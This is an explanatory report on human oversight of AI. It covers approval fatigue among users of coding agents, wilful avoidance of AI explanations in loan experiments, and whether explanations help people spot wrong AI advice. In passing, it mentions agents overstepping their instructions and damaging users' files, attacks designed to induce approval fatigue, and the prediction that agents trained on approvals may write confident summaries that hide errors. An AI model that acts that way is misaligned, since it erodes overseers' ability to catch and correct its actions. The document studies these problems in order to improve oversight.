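### Agents that ask for approval all day

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and coding agents often stop to ask permission to run a command or change a file. The request usually describes the proposed action, sometimes with a reason. The user then faces the same choice as the loan officer, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

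Reading every request properly may not be worth the time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day, each takes 10 seconds to read properly, one in 1,000 is harmful, and reading reveals half of the harmful ones. The developer would catch one harmful request every ten days on average, after more than five and a half hours of reading. At €36 an hour, that reading costs €200. The expense is justified if the typical harm is a deleted customer database, but not if it is an overwritten scratch file.

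Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents is harder than it looks because users have to do their own work while also authorising actions, judging whether each step is correct and safe, and anticipating what could go wrong later. The result is "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause it. A harmful request that a careful reader would catch can get through if it arrives after hundreds of harmless ones.

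Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accept 93% of requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Later that year, in August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently can push back. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a change.

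A controlled test gives better evidence about attention. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

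Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had nothing to lose, which makes b very small, and developers guarding their own work may do better. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall during the session, because they were equally low throughout. But the testers who clicked through requests fastest may also have been the ones who reached 50, in which case some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

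Users describe themselves as more selective. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee's reason for skipping them was that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". As the cost-benefit account would predict, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. These answers are hard to reconcile with the testers who let 86% of dangerous commands through, and self-reports about diligence deserve more suspicion than the test results.

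Users often gain little from reading an approval request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script may contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval and saw no request.

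Many users make that switch as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so at least some of them had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, rather than giving up oversight.

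### Choice, habit or exhaustion

The main alternative to the cost-benefit account is that people skip checks out of habit or bias, whatever the check is worth. Both accounts are consistent with a high acceptance rate. Researchers can distinguish them by changing only the costs or benefits of checking, which should affect how often people check only if they are weighing those costs and benefits.

Study 4 of the maze experiments comes close to that test, since the same people overrelied less when a correct answer paid more. Holstein and colleagues found a larger effect of pay in an experiment with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. With ordinary pay, participants accepted the AI's answer without trying the task themselves in 51% of cases. The rate was 20% in a group that earned a bonus for correct independent answers on photographs where the AI was unsure.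 A bonus of a few pence would not have made this difference if people were accepting the AI's answers purely out of habit.

Bonuses did not help when people could earn one on every photograph. This third group accepted the AI's answer outright in only 13% of cases, but many of its members chose to "solve" the photograph and then entered the AI's answer anyway. They were slightly less accurate than people with no bonus (63.2% compared with 64.3%), while the targeted bonus raised accuracy to 65.3%.

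Other findings support habit as an explanation. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked in blocks with and without a timer. After working under time pressure, they behaved much the same without the timer, even though checking had become easier. People who overrelied in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second. That could reflect a fixed disposition, or people may differ in how tiring they find logic puzzles.

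Irrelevant cues also affect whether people check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that a chatbot's warm tone nudged people who were uncertain to trust it instead of checking further. A warm tone doesn't make checking harder or errors less harmful, but it might make an error seem less likely. If so, people could still be weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, but with a biased estimate of how likely an error is.

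In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose exhaustion as a third possibility. In their mathematical model, explanations beyond a certain level of detail drain a person's sense of control, and the person disengages when it runs low. The model implies that people give up sooner when explanations are more detailed, and that people with a larger working memory last longer. Margondai and Mouloua tested the model only in computer simulations, so it is still a hypothesis.

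The decline among Anthropic's testers fits all three explanations. After 50 harmless requests, they may have rationally lowered their estimate of the danger, clicked without looking out of habit, or become too tired to care. A better experiment would give some testers a break, pay others more for catching dangerous commands, and change nothing for the rest. Recovery after the break would suggest exhaustion, while recovery with higher pay would suggest deliberate choice. If neither helped, habit would be the most likely explanation.

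The evidence so far suggests that much of the skipping is by choice, since small payments and clearer explanations both changed what people did. But people adjust slowly and judge the risk unreliably, so it is unwise to depend on a single remedy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several. Reviewing related actions in batches and reserving approval for actions that need human judgement would both reduce the number of decisions. Breaks and rotations would reduce tiredness. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, would interrupt the habit of accepting it.

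Mitchell and colleagues' most interesting proposal in terms of the rule is to plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. This raises q, because there are more errors to find, and it raises b if missing one has consequences for the reviewer. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to do well only on what is measured. They did not test any of the remedies they propose.

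They also see a risk that gets worse with time, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who only approve work lose the skill to judge it, so d falls. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Explanations would become quicker to read but less likely to reveal an error. The evidence that automation erodes skills comes largely from other settings, and the effect of training agents on approvals is a prediction.

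The simplest remedy may be to ask reviewers less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because attention is limited, a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks rarely. A reviewer will read five requests but not three hundred. Anthropic reports that a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do only limited damage, reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%. Its automated check goes further, but an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

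## When people prefer not to know the reasons

Even a useful explanation that takes no effort to read can be unwelcome because of what it might reveal. Suppose a loan officer earns a bonus when borrowers repay, and suspects that the AI's credit score penalises women. If the officer opens the explanation and it confirms the suspicion, the officer must either risk the bonus or knowingly go along with the penalty. An officer who leaves the explanation closed can follow the score without facing that choice. This is wilful ignorance, which means declining available information because knowing it would make a self-serving choice harder to justify.

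### The moral wiggle room experiment

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced the usual test for wilful ignorance in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One participant chooses between two options that set both their own pay and an anonymous stranger's. A coin flip determines beforehand whether the two people's interests conflict.

| Option | Chooser gets | Stranger gets if interests conflict | Stranger gets if interests align |
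|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Some choosers knew from the start that taking $6 instead of $5 would cost the stranger $4. In this group, 74% chose B, the $5 option. Others saw only their own pay but could click a button, free of charge, to see the stranger's. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), reports that 44% never clicked. When taking the $6 did hurt the stranger, only 37% of this second group chose B: none of those who hadn't clicked and 75% of those who had.

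Larson and Capra (2009) tabulate these results in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. They suspected that people might have avoided the button because a click takes a little effort and delays payment, and because doing nothing can feel more innocent than doing harm. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's pay and one that didn't, and every chooser had to open one of them. The researchers couldn't tell who had opened which. 53% opened the folder that didn't reveal the stranger's pay, and all of them then took the larger payment. The experiment had only 27 choosers across all its conditions, so the percentage is imprecise, but saving effort can't explain the choice between two folders.

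Later studies have mostly found the same thing. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 of them and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) avoided the information. But the rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies, and some experiments, including ones with Norwegian participants and with donations, found no effect. Small changes in the wording of the question can also shift the result a good deal.

### How much of the avoidance is wilful

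When someone doesn't open an explanation, we can't tell from that alone whether they were lazy, indifferent or wilfully ignorant. Lazy people would look if it took no effort. Indifferent people would make the same choice whatever the explanation said. Wilfully ignorant people avoid the explanation because they care about the answer, and knowing it would make it harder to do what they want.

A simple way to estimate how much of the avoidance was wilful is to subtract the people who may have been indifferent. In the original experiment, 44% avoided the information, and 26% took the $6 when they knew it would hurt the stranger. The remaining 18 points look like wilful ignorance. Exley and Kessler (2021) explain in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* why this estimate is unreliable. Selfish people may still prefer not to know, because it lets them feel better about being selfish. Generous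 people may skip the button out of confusion and then be pleasantly surprised to keep the dollar.

Exley and Kessler therefore ran a control version of the game in which the only change was that the chooser's payment went to another participant. Choosers then had no selfish choice to excuse, so any remaining avoidance must have had another cause. Across four studies with 4,626 people in total, people's concern about looking selfish, to themselves or to others, accounted for at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game. The rest might come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a reluctance to choose between two people's interests.

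Wilful ignorance explains only a minority of the avoidance, even in a game that economists designed to bring it out. If a bank's logs show that staff left explanations unopened, the bank shouldn't assume that they have something to hide.

### Three motives for wanting to know

*How People Decide What They Want to Know* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2020) proposes a broader account, in which people estimate how information will affect what they do, how they feel and how well they understand the world, then combine the three estimates into an overall value.

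Sharot and Sunstein's *Would You Want to Know?* gives an example from Cass Sunstein's family. When doctors found that his father had a fatal brain tumour, his mother told him that he just had headaches. The truth would have hurt him, he could have done nothing about it, and she may have thought that it wouldn't help him make sense of his life. Tali Sharot, in contrast, immediately accepted a genetic test during pregnancy because she wanted to know the results, even though she had no idea what she would do with them.

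The earlier rule for when checking pays covers only the first motive, usefulness. Adding the other two gives

q × d × b + h + u > c

where h is the value of how knowing will feel and u is the value of understanding more. (This is again a simplification for illustration.) Both can be negative. In the earlier example, a check was worth €0.20 to the loan officer and cost €0.30. If a better layout cut the cost to €0.05, the officer would start checking. But suppose the officer would pay €0.50 to avoid finding out that the score penalises women. The left side is then 0.20 − 0.50 = −€0.30, and the officer leaves the explanation closed even if reading it costs nothing. A shorter or clearer explanation won't help.

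Beretta and Rinzivillo apply the three motives to AI explanations and add that people misjudge all three in predictable ways. In one of their examples, someone reads too much, repeatedly asking a forecasting agent why it predicts a bad outcome. This person believes that understanding the reasons will make it possible to change the outcome, but it depends on events outside anyone's control. Someone who uses an AI assistant for financial planning may read too little, skipping the notes on "limitations" to avoid anxiety. People tend to overestimate how strongly and how long bad news will upset them, which makes skipping more likely. After a few weeks with an assistant, users may also think they know how it works and stop reading its explanations.

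These suggestions are plausible, but they come from a position paper that did not test them. The framework can also fit almost any behaviour after the fact. If someone reads an explanation, we can say it seemed useful or interesting, and if they don't, we can say it seemed useless or unpleasant. To test the framework, a study would have to change one motive while holding the others constant.

### An experiment with real loans

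Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, ran an experiment that comes close. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants played loan officers for a private US lender. The registered plan, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 people from Prolific. Rand's *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026) reports a final number of 2,512.

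Participants reviewed pairs of unemployed people who had each asked for $10,000 to cover living expenses. They saw details such as each person's income, family size, race and gender. In each pair, the AI estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both. The loans were real, and participants knew that if Chan's random draw selected their response, their answers alone would determine which loans the lender approved.

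Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others earned $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper. Only this second group could lose money by overriding the AI.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. The repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the score and less likely to look at the reasons for it. Altiorem reports that avoidance of explanations rose by 8.8 percentage points. The Harvard Business School AI Institute, describing a draft from December 2025, puts the increase at about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness.

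Participants who chose not to see the explanation had some reason to expect that it would matter. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to fund both borrowers. Altiorem reports this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Participants' estimates of who would repay did not explain the increase, so those who overrode the AI seem to have objected to its reasons rather than doubted its forecast. Still, roughly three-quarters of those who learned about the role of race and gender followed the recommendation.

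### Phone numbers in place of race and gender

People with the repayment bonus may have been less interested in explanations for reasons unrelated to discrimination, such as wanting to get on with the task or thinking the explanation wouldn't help them predict repayment. To find out, Chan ran a version in which participants saw whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even, instead of the borrower's race and gender. The explanation still took effort to read, but it could no longer reveal discrimination.

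The gap between the two pay groups almost vanished with phone numbers, and it also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial. If people with the repayment bonus had simply disliked extra reading, they should have skipped these explanations more often than the other group too. The smaller gaps suggest that the possibility of learning about discrimination put them off.

Chan writes in the 2026 abstract that the effect "faded" under these conditions. The word in an earlier abstract, quoted in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), was "disappeared". "Faded" means a small gap could remain, so a little of the avoidance may have had other causes.

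Most participants who skipped the explanation were probably not trying to avoid knowing the reasons. If 55% skipped it overall and the two pay groups differed by about 9 points, then about 59% skipped it with the repayment bonus and about 50% with the fixed bonus. The repayment bonus would then account for roughly one in seven of the people who skipped it in the repayment group. This rough estimate leaves out anyone in the fixed-bonus group who also preferred not to know, but it fits Exley and Kessler's finding that most avoidance has other causes.

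The result for financial explanations also suggests how a lender could make its oversight look better than it is. If its explanations listed only income and debts, staff who earn bonuses for repaid loans would probably open them more often. The lender could then report that staff read a larger share of explanations, even though nobody had learned anything about the role of race.

### What other people think of looking away

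Chan also asked participants to judge other people's decisions. Under the registered plan, they could reduce another participant's bonus by paying one cent for each dollar removed. They judged someone who knew that the AI had used race, someone who didn't know, and someone who had turned down the chance to find out.

According to Altiorem, participants took away an average of 13.3% of the earnings of people who had the repayment bonus and accepted biased recommendations. The penalties were 51.0% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. Altiorem doesn't identify the comparison group, so it is unclear whether participants thought choosing not to know was worse than knowing, or only worse than never having the chance to know.

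Grossman and Hua cite a less reassuring experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber, in which ignorance still protected people from some of the blame. In Chan's experiment, punishing someone cost almost nothing, and participants read in the question itself that the person had refused to look. Colleagues in a bank would seldom know that about each other.

### The employment gap

People can also turn down a valuable explanation by mistake. Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and earned more for accurate predictions. They also stated the most they would pay for an explanation. Under the standard method Chan used, a random draw set the price, and participants bought the explanation only if the price was no higher than their stated amount. Since that amount didn't affect the price, participants did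 best by stating their true maximum.

In the example the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes, the AI labels a borrower "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. The explanation would reveal whether the gap was the reason. Participants first said how much they would pay for the explanation. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate, so the gap was no cause for concern, though the AI may have treated it as one.

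Learning about the certificate makes the explanation more valuable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the gap has a 50% chance of being the reason for the label, and that before hearing about the certificate, a participant thinks the borrower has a 70% chance of defaulting whatever the reason. At that point, the participant should predict default with or without the explanation, so the explanation is worth nothing.

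Now the participant learns about the certificate. If the AI applied the label because of the gap, the label was a mistake and the chance of default is only 20%. If the AI had another reason, the chance is still 70%. Without the explanation, the chance of default averages 45%, so the participant predicts repayment and is right 55% of the time. With the explanation, the participant predicts repayment in the first case (right 80% of the time) and default in the second (right 70% of the time), for an average of 75%.

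| What the participant knows | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only that there was a gap | 70% | 70% |
| That the gap was for study | 55% | 75% |

If a correct prediction earns $1, the explanation's value has risen from nothing to 20 cents. But participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for it after learning about the certificate. Perhaps they felt they now knew about the gap and had no further questions, which would be an example of the overconfidence Beretta and Rinzivillo describe.

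When Chan walked participants through the logic in a short tutorial, the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation rose by 23.7%. This suggests they had misunderstood what the explanation was for, rather than avoided it on purpose. The mistake matters for oversight because human reviewers are most useful when they know something the AI doesn't. A loan officer who has learned something relevant by talking to the applicant has the most to gain from the explanation, but may also be the most likely to think it unnecessary.

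### From online participants to loan officers

Chan's participants were not loan officers, and their bonuses were a dollar or less. A loan officer with a real bonus at stake might be much more tempted to avoid learning the reasons for a decision. But a loan officer also has a manager and colleagues who may ask questions, and a bank that discriminates risks a lawsuit. It is hard to guess which influence would be stronger.

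The experiment also made the moral issue unusually obvious, because the most revealing explanation listed race and gender among the AI's reasons. A bank's model is more likely to pick up race indirectly, for example through the applicant's postcode. An officer could read an explanation that lists the postcode and still avoid concluding that race affected the decision. Counting how many explanations people open would not detect this form of wilful ignorance, because it would affect how they interpret the explanations.

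Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. This suggests that professionals will question an AI when asked to, but it doesn't show whether they would avoid its reasons if their pay depended on following it.

### Remedies for deliberate avoidance

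The simplest remedy is to show the explanation unless the overseer chooses to hide it. In Grossman's *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), 45% of choosers in the wiggle room game stayed ignorant when they had to click to see the stranger's pay, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Such a change could work on both lazy and wilfully ignorant staff, so a bank wouldn't need to find out which kind it had.

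The 3% is too optimistic for AI explanations, though. The stranger's pay is a single number, and anyone who sees it on the screen knows it. An officer who is shown an explanation by default can't claim not to have had the information, but can still easily ignore a paragraph, as the students in the tutoring experiment by Bahel and colleagues soon did.

Altiorem suggests that rules such as the EU AI Act may remove the excuse of not knowing the reasons for a decision, but Article 14 of the Act still lets an officer choose not to look at them.

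A bank could also pay the person who checks the AI's recommendations a fixed salary instead of linking their pay to profit. *Inconvenient Truths*, another experiment on wilful ignorance, found that people avoided information more when the fair choice would cost them more, while the size of the benefit to the other person made little difference. Protecting officers from losing money when they approve a loan may therefore do more to stop them avoiding the AI's reasons than telling them how much the loan would mean to the applicant.

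Chan's result is compatible with the maze experiments, in which higher pay led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Finding an error in a maze could only increase a person's earnings, whereas the explanation in Chan's experiment could give people a reason to act against their own financial interest. Bonuses for accurate review may therefore encourage people to read explanations, while bonuses for profitable loans may discourage it when the reasons might be embarrassing. A fixed salary isn't a complete solution, since about half of Chan's participants with the fixed bonus also skipped the explanation.

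A third possibility is to treat refusing to look as a fault in itself, as Chan's participants did when they imposed penalties. An employer would have to record whether each overseer opened the explanation, and tell overseers in advance that it will not accept "I didn't know" as an excuse from someone who could have known. Staff might then open every explanation without reading it, so the employer would also need to ask them occasionally what the reasons were.

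Blame can also backfire. Linh Vu, who studies wilful ignorance, warns that moralising threatens people's self-image and so gives them more reason not to know. Vu recommends making the ethical option the default and encouraging people to feel good about doing the right thing, although the effect of avoiding moral language still needs systematic testing. A bank that followed this advice would present explanations as an ordinary part of the file and penalise only people who went out of their way to avoid them.

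Finally, the bank can give the explanations to someone who has no reason to avoid them. Altiorem lists access for auditors as one possible policy. An auditor whose pay doesn't depend on whether loans are repaid loses nothing by finding that a score penalises women, and can look at hundreds of decisions at once.

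## Whether readers can tell right advice from wrong

Auditors and loan officers who are willing to read every explanation still have to work out which of the AI's recommendations are wrong. Discernment measures this ability as the difference between how often a person follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. A loan officer who follows 80% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones has a discernment of 30 percentage points. One who follows 80% of both has no discernment, and would do just as well by rejecting one in five recommendations at random.

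### Why more agreement is not better oversight

Explanations can improve decisions without helping readers tell right advice from wrong. In the invented example below, a bank's AI is right about 80 of every 100 applicants. Adding explanations makes the loan officer 15 percentage points more likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
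| Follows right advice | 70% | 85% |
| Follows wrong advice | 50% | 65% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 20 points |
| AI errors caught (of 20) | 10 | 7 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 80) | 24 | 12 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 66 | 75 |

With explanations, the officer makes 75 right decisions instead of 66, but catches fewer of the AI's errors. All of the improvement comes from rejecting fewer right recommendations. A bank that tracked only accuracy would call the explanations a success and not notice that the officer was missing more errors. It would get 80 right decisions if nobody reviewed the recommendations.

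To put this generally, let a be the AI's chance of being right, R the share of right advice a person follows and W the share of wrong advice. If there are only two possible answers, the share of right decisions is

a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

When R and W both rise by x, this share rises by (2a − 1) × x, which is positive for any AI that is right more than half the time. In the example, the rise is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. Anything that makes people trust the AI more has the same effect, so a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that an explanation helped anyone judge the advice.

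The formula also shows how much discernment a reviewer needs to improve on the AI alone. The errors the reviewer catches have to outnumber the right recommendations the reviewer rejects:

(1 − a) × (1 − W) > a × (1 − R)

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the officer has to reject wrong advice more than four times as often as right advice. With one that is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 19. An officer who wrongly rejects just 2% of right recommendations would then have to catch more than 38% of the wrong ones. (This treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. If a missed error does far more damage than a needless override, a reviewer with less discernment can still be worth having.)

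### Switching to the AI's answer

In the drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, which gives a direct measure of discernment. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, a discernment of 14 percentage points.

Participants therefore had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but they did no better than if they had always copied the AI. By the rough split estimated earlier, 100 cases include 25 in which only the AI is right and 18 in which only the person is. Switching at the rates participants did would fix 12 answers and spoil 6, for a net gain of 6. Always switching to the AI's answer would fix 25 and spoil 18, for a net gain of 7. Participants' final answers were right 72.3% of the time, just below the AI's 73%.

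The format of the explanation made a large difference to how often people switched, and much less to whether they switched at the right moments:

| Explanation and reader | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

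People new to AI found the long text very convincing, and were almost as likely to switch to a wrong answer after reading it as to correct a mistake. The −6 for bar charts means that experienced users switched more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The researchers compared these small subgroups only descriptively, so that difference could easily be noise.

The paper says that people with the text explanation were 6.5 times as likely to switch as people with no explanation, but 6.5 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an event is common. Odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. If 36% of people switch without an explanation, the odds are 0.56, and multiplying them by 6.5 gives a chance of about 79%, roughly twice as high. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 21.7, and it applies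 to people without AI experience. For those with experience, the same model gives a ratio of only 1.8.

In the same model, each doubling of the time people spent on their first answer cut their odds of switching by 18%, although slower first answers were no more accurate. People seem to have stuck with answers they had worked on, whether or not the answers were right. This complicates the idea that people should make up their own minds first.

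### Medical students and wrong diagnoses

In a larger experiment, reported in *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China 15 written cases each. For each case, students assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and then revised their probabilities. They earned more the closer their answers were to the correct diagnosis. About half the students, chosen at random, also saw a short explanation, which typically listed the symptoms that pointed to the recommended diagnosis.

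Explanations raised the probability that students gave the correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. The AI was right far more often than wrong, so explanations raised the average probability by about 3 percentage points.

The paper is a rough draft, and its abstract gives different figures, a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. At this level of AI accuracy, these imply a net gain of about 1.9 points, but the abstract also gives the net gain as 3.2. The paper's tables support the 3.2, so the mistake is probably in the 4.3 and 4.6.

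The average doesn't show what happened to the students who most resemble an overseer, those who had the right diagnosis before the AI gave them a wrong one. They first put the right diagnosis at about 80%. After wrong advice, they put it at 35.7% if the advice had no explanation and 21.3% if it had one. Most of the drop therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the explanation added 14.4 points. Students who started with a wrong diagnosis and then got right advice gained almost the same amount from the explanation, 13.8 points.

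Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. Take a student who has no idea and gives each diagnosis 20%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, that student should end up giving the AI's choice exactly the AI's accuracy, about 73%. A student who ends up at 90% is treating the AI as 90% accurate. The same calculation, with different starting points, gives these averages:

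| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy students acted on, no explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy students acted on, with explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

Students trusted the AI somewhat more when it was right, with or without an explanation. Explanations raised their trust in right advice by 4.3 points and in wrong advice by 3.4 points, so the gap hardly changed.

Knowing more medicine did not protect students from wrong advice. For the quarter of students whose initial diagnoses were most accurate, explanations raised accuracy by 4.2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 10.0 when it was wrong, for a net gain of about 0.4 points. These students had more correct initial diagnoses than the others, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them.

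Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is more than 85% confident, and they estimate from a simulation that this would raise the average gain from 3.2 to 3.8 points. This might well improve diagnoses, but reviewers would get a recommendation without an explanation when the AI is less confident, which is when they have the most reason to ask for one.

### One field experiment, three conclusions

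Unlike medical cases, many real decisions have no known answer, which makes it easier to mistake agreement for quality, as the history of one study shows. In 2024, MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, had to screen proposals for a health-equity competition. Its researchers and their academic partners collected 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals from 228 screeners, 72 of them experts. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

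An optimistic first draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, reported that screeners followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale on criteria calling for personal judgement, but that rationales made no difference on factual criteria. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for managers from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, called AI with rationales "particularly effective" because people were more likely to follow it.

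By 2025 the title had changed to *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In this version, screeners with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those with none, but rationales increased compliance without improving quality. According to a September 2026 iStart news report, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version finds that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not.

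The same experiment showed an advantage for explanations in the first draft but no benefit in the later versions. The first draft's main result was about how often people followed the AI, while the later versions also cover whether they were right to follow it.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the newest version, describes the errors in more detail. The researchers compared each decision with the view of four experts. Rationales made screeners readier to accept the AI's rejections, so they let through fewer weak proposals but turned down substantially more good ones. Overall agreement with the AI was about 75% with or without a rationale, so a manager who watched only that rate would have missed the change. Among people who hadn't seen the AI's advice, agreement was 54%.

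This is limited evidence about errors, because four experts can be wrong about an early-stage idea, and rejecting a proposal they liked isn't a mistake in the way that missing a case of appendicitis is. The first draft also has a more hopeful result. Screeners who clicked around more when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially if they were shown a rationale. Perhaps the rationale gave them something to investigate, though they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

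### Plain and persuasive wording

If explanations work by persuading, a more persuasive explanation should do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Depending on their group, they saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, either alone or with a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping, and participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

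No style of explanation made a detectable difference to accuracy, although the researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the wording became more persuasive. Explanations did affect how often people followed the AI, and the neutral one produced the clearest increase. Extremely persuasive text had less effect, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language off-putting. A company that wants people to accept its system's advice apparently needs only a calm paragraph of reasons.

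In an unplanned follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction could tell the two apart fairly well. The other groups agreed with the AI more often, but much of that extra agreement came when the AI was wrong, which suggests that the explanations made people less able to tell. A smaller share of people also did better than the AI with persuasive text (22.5% and 23.8%) than with the prediction alone (30.0%) or a neutral explanation (31.2%), but that difference could be due to chance.

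### Cues that people mistake for evidence

Some explanations make people reject more advice, but that doesn't guarantee they can tell right advice from wrong either. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl. An AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw which words had influenced the prediction and decided whether to override it. They were 4.5 points more likely to override it when the highlighted words revealed gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they concerned the job, such as "research" or "schools", but these overrides were no more accurate.

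Participants had good reason to be suspicious, because an AI that relies on "he" to identify professors is relying on a stereotype. But its prediction can still be right, and if the man is a professor, overriding the AI introduces an error. Some people would accept such errors on principle, as some of Chan's participants apparently did when they funded borrowers whom the AI had marked down for race or gender. But replacing one biased prediction with one person's guess leaves the stereotype in the system, so the explanation would have been more useful to someone who could retrain the model.

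The same habit could also lead participants to miss bias. This model could infer gender from job-related words such as "nurturing", just as a credit model can infer race from a postcode, and participants would then see nothing to object to.

De-Arteaga concludes that explanations make decisions neither better nor fairer. But *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an evaluation of parole decisions, found that explanations addressing fairness directly made decisions fairer, so they may do better than highlighted words.

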